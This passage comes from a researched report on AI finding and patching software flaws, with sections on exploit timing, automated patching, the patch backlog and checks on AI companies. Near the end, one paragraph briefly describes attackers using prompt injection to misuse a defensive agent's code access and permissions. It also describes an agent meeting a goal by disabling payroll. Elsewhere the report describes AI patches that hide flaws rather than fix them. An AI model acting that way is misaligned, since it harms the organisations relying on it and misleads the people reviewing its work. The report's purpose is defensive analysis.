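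Most of the fall in time-to-exploit happened too early for AI agents to explain it, since the mean had already reached minus one day in 2024. Nor does AI explain why criminal groups now hand off access to hacked networks faster. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. The median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), this is because the groups now work together directly, and the first installs the second's tools during the initial break-in. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

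The figures for 2026 are more consistent with attackers using AI. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 to 75. The researchers suggested that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and thought it "possible" that attackers were using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits. CVE-GENIE showed in 2025 that AI agents can do this, but it is still a guess that criminals are doing it on a large scale.

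Fast attacks are easy to confuse with attacks that use AI, as one case from Google's data shows. Hacktron, an AI research agent used for defence, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. Google's account does not mention any of the attackers using AI.

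Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports more mixed evidence from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, much as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, which is about the usual rate.

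Of the 23,019 findings that Anthropic reported from Project Glasswing, Garrity also counted only 126 that had reached CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, and one that attackers had exploited. He takes this as a sign of hype. It could also mean that AI is finding flaws faster than people can check and fix them, which is what Schneier feared about patching.

All these counts could understate AI's role. Google recognised the criminals' zero-day as AI work partly because of that invented severity score, which a more careful criminal would have deleted.

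### Grossman's objection

Jeremiah Grossman, who runs the security start-up Root Evidence, thinks the whole debate wrongly assumes that attackers were short of flaws and exploits. In *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn’t Change a Thing*, Grossman (2026) accepts that AI is impressively good at finding flaws and writing exploits. But companies already have long backlogs of unpatched flaws, and attackers ignore about 98% of them. Most break-ins still begin with phishing, reused passwords, forgotten systems or flaws that are years old. Criminals run a business, so they have no reason to change methods that still work.

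He later published supporting figures in *The Vulnpocalypse Report* (Grossman, 2026). Of the 253,912 flaws that entered the CVE catalogue between January 2018 and mid-July 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 3,769, or 1.48%. The share stayed below 2.2% in every full year, although the number of new flaws grew 2.5 times. In 81% of the exploited cases, a patch existed before the first confirmed attack, according to Root Evidence (2026), and for 2026 the median gap between patch and attack was 116 days. Grossman also found no rise in the share of zero-days.

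Grossman's median of 116 days and Mandiant's minus seven measure different things. Mandiant's figure is a mean, and the flaws that dominated its investigations were zero-days in large companies' servers. Grossman used public lists of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's, where a third of the entries for early 2026 were in website-building software such as WordPress plug-ins. The times in his data also varied widely, with attackers exploiting a third of the already-patched flaws within 30 days of the patch and nearly another third more than a year after it.

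Root Evidence sells help in picking out the few flaws that matter, so the result suits its business. The result is still good evidence that more known flaws do not automatically mean more attacks, but it is weaker evidence about the future. If the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws grows too, and no list includes zero-days that nobody has noticed. The data also end about a month after Anthropic made a Mythos-class model generally available, which is very early because so many attacks come a year or more after the patch.

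Grossman offers two possible reasons why attackers leave so many flaws alone. They may prefer the tools and methods they already have, in which case AI exploits that are easy to produce would change little. Or there may be too few attackers to exploit more flaws. If so, AI could remove that limit by letting unskilled people attack and letting one criminal do the work of a team, as the extortionist who used Claude Code did in 2025.

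## What do the authors tell defenders to do?

In the October 2025 essay, Adkins and her co-authors warn about attackers and then forecast how defence might develop, in four overlapping phases, but they don't give defenders specific steps to take now. Their practical advice is in the August 2025 LinkedIn post, the April 2026 briefing for security chiefs and the essays that Schneier wrote in 2026.

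### The four phases

Today, if a hospital's payroll program has a flaw, an outside researcher or staff at the company that sold the program might find it. The company writes a patch, and the hospital tests it before installing it, because a bad update could stop everyone's pay. If the patch is still faulty, the hospital suffers the outage but can demand a repair from the company.

In phase one, AI lets many more people look for flaws. Adkins and colleagues compare this with reverse engineering, working out how a program operates without its source code. That was slow manual work until tools such as IDA Pro, which turns machine code into readable instructions, let many more people do it. AI could follow the same path, starting as tools that experts script for themselves and becoming something almost anybody can use, while experts move on to problems that need more creativity. Someone in the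 hospital's IT department could then find the payroll flaw without years of training. The software company would still have to write the patch, and installing it would be just as risky for the hospital.

Phase two is VulnOps, a permanent and largely automated function for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The name comes from DevOps, the practice of combining the work of writing software with the work of running it, and automating the steps between them. The authors thought organisations might subscribe to VulnOps as a service or build it themselves. In the essay that Schneier (2026) wrote with Raghavan, AI agents repeatedly test each suspected flaw against a working system until they have ruled out false alarms and confirmed the fixes. The hospital would routinely search its payroll program for flaws and send the company better evidence. The company would still have to write the patch,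 and might receive the same report from a hundred other customers.

Phase three moves the search for vulnerabilities into the companies that make the software. Many of them already use continuous integration and continuous delivery, which automatically tests each code change and prepares it for release. The authors would add a stage, which they call continuous discovery/continuous repair (CD/CR), that finds and patches vulnerabilities before release. If it works, the payroll flaw is fixed before the hospital receives the program, but a bad automatic fix would reach every customer inside the product. The authors expect buyers to encourage the change, since large organisations already vet their suppliers' security and could make an AI scan a condition of purchase.

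In phase four, the self-healing network, the hospital's own agents find the flaw in the running program, write a patch and install it without waiting for the company. The hospital now bears nearly all the risk. If the patch miscalculates everyone's tax, the company can reasonably reply that it didn't write that code, and its next official update may clash with the hospital's version. Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that such patches raise questions about correctness, compatibility, liability and customers' right to repair what they have bought.

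Schneier has returned to this problem twice. *How AI can boost defenders* (Rosenblatt, 2026) reports that he expected a vendor to object if a customer modified its product every other day on an AI's advice. In April 2026 Schneier wrote that software licences would have to change, because vendors currently control when patches come out, and that this was a policy matter, not a technological one. A reader of his blog raised cost as another obstacle. The reader's team uses a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, that costs $100,000 per licence, so he could not let bots use it at will.

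Schneier suggests that when a vulnerable program can't be patched, AI could inspect whatever is sent to it and block attacks before they arrive. That seems more realistic for the hospital, since it doesn't change the company's code.

### Can AI write the patches?

CD/CR and the self-healing network both need AI to write patches that people can trust. When Adkins recorded Google's *The One With Heather Adkins* in November 2025, security specialists were debating whether to accept AI-written fixes without human review. She declined to predict where that debate would be in two years.

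Adkins's own employer, Google, still has people review AI-written patches. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes security patches, two days before the CSO essay came out. Human researchers checked every patch before sending it to a project. In July 2026 Google offered customers a preview. Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that CodeMender builds and runs exploits in a sealed-off environment to see whether a flaw is real. It then drafts a fix for a developer to review, Tarre (2026) reported in *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities*.

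A week later Google began attaching CodeMender's patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects. The patches fix only memory errors in C and C++ programs. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that the system tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and leaves the program's functions intact. Google engineers then review the patch, a step the company describes as temporary. Kilian and Ingram do not say how many patches maintainers accept.

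Automatic checks of this kind can pass a bad patch. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reported that researchers at Northwestern University tested AI agents on 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. In an example from PHP, a poor patch raises an error whenever the input looks unusual. This stops the crash but also rejects some calls that PHP is supposed to handle, and PHP's existing tests don't catch the difference. The researchers consider such a patch worse than none, because it makes an open flaw look closed.

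High scores therefore need careful interpretation. In *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in an older benchmark. The researchers suspected that the model might have memorised some of the published fixes. The benchmark also tried only one crashing input per flaw.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work for the password manager company 1Password, tried to avoid the memory problem by choosing six serious flaws disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write thousands of patches under varying conditions, sometimes giving the models wrong information about the cause, as a busy developer might. Of 6,080 valid attempts, 26% fixed the flaw completely, according to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*.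 Another 20% fixed the flaw but changed how the program worked, and 54% left it open, added a new one, or both, according to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page.

Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated patching was more likely to alter a program, or to add or hide flaws, than to fix them. That is probably too pessimistic as a general estimate. They deliberately chose complicated flaws, and the two AI models did most of the grading. 1Password also acknowledged in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* that its constraints, such as cost limits and default settings, may have limited the tools' performance.

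Newer models may do better. Google says its Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical flaws, as Zorz (2026) reported in October in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, but a maker's description is no substitute for tests like these. For now, the hospital would be unwise to let an agent patch its payroll unattended, mainly because bad patches so often look fine.

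### The backlog

Maintainers also need time to read the patches. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to a dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). Of the 530 flaws rated high or critical, maintainers had patched 75. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes. It also admitted that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

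In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He was right to want the details, but the low number of patches is fairly easy to explain. Volunteers maintain much of this software, they took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and the usual deadline is 90 days.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Anthropic reported that its business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. This is the most encouraging number for VulnOps, because an organisation that owns the code can approve the fix itself. But Anthropic did not say how many of the patches were correct, which is an important omission given the Northwestern result.

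Open-source maintainers may cope better when a patch comes with the report. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an OpenAI initiative in which the security company Trail of Bits sends them patches and new tests. By August, maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of Trail of Bits's 2,036 reports, or 23%, by the company's own count. Anthropic's share in May was 6%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since projects apply to join Patch the Planet and are presumably keener than average. A merged patch isn't necessarily a good one, either. Mierczuk and colleagues used two patches from the initiative to illustrate the limits of AI repair.

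Google's white paper *Combating AI-driven threats* (July 2026) gives the fullest description of VulnOps in practice. The company describes scanning code during development, with cheap models for broad coverage and the best ones for the riskiest software. AI models recommend patches, automated exploits confirm that a flaw is dangerous, and Google can reverse a patch that disrupts a service. Patching runs around the clock. Google says it keeps human review, but also that agents work independently under "high-level supervision", so it is unclear how many patches a person reads. The paper gives no figures for flaws removed or patches that went wrong, and it ends by advertising a product.

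There seems to be no survey of how many organisations have adopted VulnOps, and no published trial of a self-healing network in which customers patch a vendor's program themselves. The evidence so far comes from AI companies, a few very large software makers and open-source projects that had outside help, and none of it covers an ordinary hospital.

### What to do in the meantime

In August 2025 Adkins and Evron mostly recommended measures that security teams already knew. They told organisations to shrink their attack surface, the parts of their systems an attacker can reach, by retiring old software, deleting unused code and restricting which programs can run. They also said buyers should demand resilience instead of features, including "hot-patching", which means repairing a program while it runs. Organisations should also pay to find their own flaws before attackers do, and give outsiders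 a safe way to report the rest.

Two of their suggestions were less routine. The first was deception, which they liked because it can work regardless of which tool the attacker uses. For instance, a false password left on a server should set off an alarm whether a person or an AI agent tries it. The second was for customers to form coalitions, because vendors listen to customers and a group can press for better security more effectively than a single hospital can.

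Adkins argued further for old-fashioned precautions on Google's podcast that November. She compared a good network to a castle with a moat, several walls and a keep. She expected AI attackers to make mistakes and waste time on things that don't work, so each extra barrier would give them more to get wrong. She also wanted defenders to concentrate on "nodes", such as the system that controls who has access to what, where one improvement makes many attacks harder. These precautions don't depend on forecasting AI correctly, and they would also help against the phishing and reused passwords that Grossman says still begin most break-ins.

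The briefing that Evron led in April 2026, *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, is the closest the three authors come to a plan. It sets out eleven priority actions, with time horizons from this week to a year. Organisations should point AI agents at their own code this week and have VulnOps running within a year. Six months earlier, in October 2025, VulnOps was still something that "might emerge". An organisation that began when the briefing came out would have until April 2027, so it is too early to say whether the timetable is realistic.

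The briefing also names products, including one from Evron's company, Knostic. That is a reason to compare alternatives before buying a product it recommends, but it has little bearing on whether defenders should scan their own code.

The briefing admits that deciding how quickly to patch is a harder problem. Attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a legitimate update, so some organisations wait for others to install it first and discover any problem. But waiting has also become riskier, because a published patch may now be enough for attackers to produce an exploit. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reported in November that, according to Google, an AI framework had done this with no human involved.

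As a compromise, defenders could rush the updates that close serious flaws and delay the routine ones, but an attacker who can poison an update can presumably label it urgent. In the self-healing network, Schneier wants defensive AIs to share their discoveries and fixes with one another, which one of his readers called "a supply-chain attack in reverse". That would make the dilemma worse, because a poisoned fix could spread by the same route as a good one.

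Attackers could also exploit the defenders' agents. To search and repair an organisation's software, an agent needs access to the code and often permission to run commands, and attackers who manipulated the agent through prompt injection could misuse both. The genie problem applies too, since an agent told to leave no vulnerabilities in the payroll program could satisfy the request by switching payroll off. Schneier and Raghavan's principle of "least privilege", under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, should therefore apply to these agents, even though it limits how much they can fix.

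Most organisations will also struggle to pay for these measures. Google budgets separately for the computing, the models and the staff. Kilian and Ingram say continuous scanning with the best models is too expensive for most open-source projects, and a reader of Schneier's blog wrote that his organisation was "already crushed by thousands of outstanding vulns" before AI found any more. Shared services could lower the cost of finding vulnerabilities, but somebody at each organisation still has to install the patches. Schneier told his Google interviewers that companies often find it cheaper to stay vulnerable, because other people bear much of the cost of a breach. He thinks the remedy is to make companies pay that cost, but a checklist for security chiefs can't do that.

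Schneier and Raghavan recommend wrapping equipment in restrictive layers if nobody can patch it or its flaws are hard to verify. A fridge, thermostat or industrial controller should sit behind a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic, and should not connect freely to the internet. They call these "bog-standard security ideas". The firewall is also software, and XBOW and Hacktron both found serious flaws in products meant to control network access. That is presumably why Schneier and Raghavan say the firewall must be constantly updated. It still makes sense to have one firewall to patch instead of a thousand devices.

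### Checks on the AI companies

Schneier and Lie addressed their recommendations to governments and AI companies. In April 2026, when Anthropic was letting only about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview, they objected that a private company was deciding which critical systems got defended first. They proposed internationally coordinated independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They did not ask for powerful models to be made widely available.

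Their best argument for research access is that specialists in fields such as medical devices or power stations might get far more out of the model in those fields than the large companies on Anthropic's list, which know browsers and operating systems. An attacker with the same specialist knowledge might do so too. The authors don't say who would conduct the audits or pay for the access, and they expect regulation to be slow and difficult.

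Audits would not repair anything either. In June, Schneier (2026) shared an article by Melissa Hathaway without comment in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She calls for governments and companies to coordinate patching on a large scale and invest in automated repair. Her article addresses the backlog more directly than his own proposals do.

Anthropic has since met part of the demand for figures. In May it reported that reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical. This partly answers Schneier and Lie's complaint about false alarms, but Anthropic chose what to publish, and outsiders can't check the rest. In June Schneier was still complaining that the company "just says 'trust us'". In the same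 post he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and a reader pointed out that he couldn't know that without the data he was asking for.
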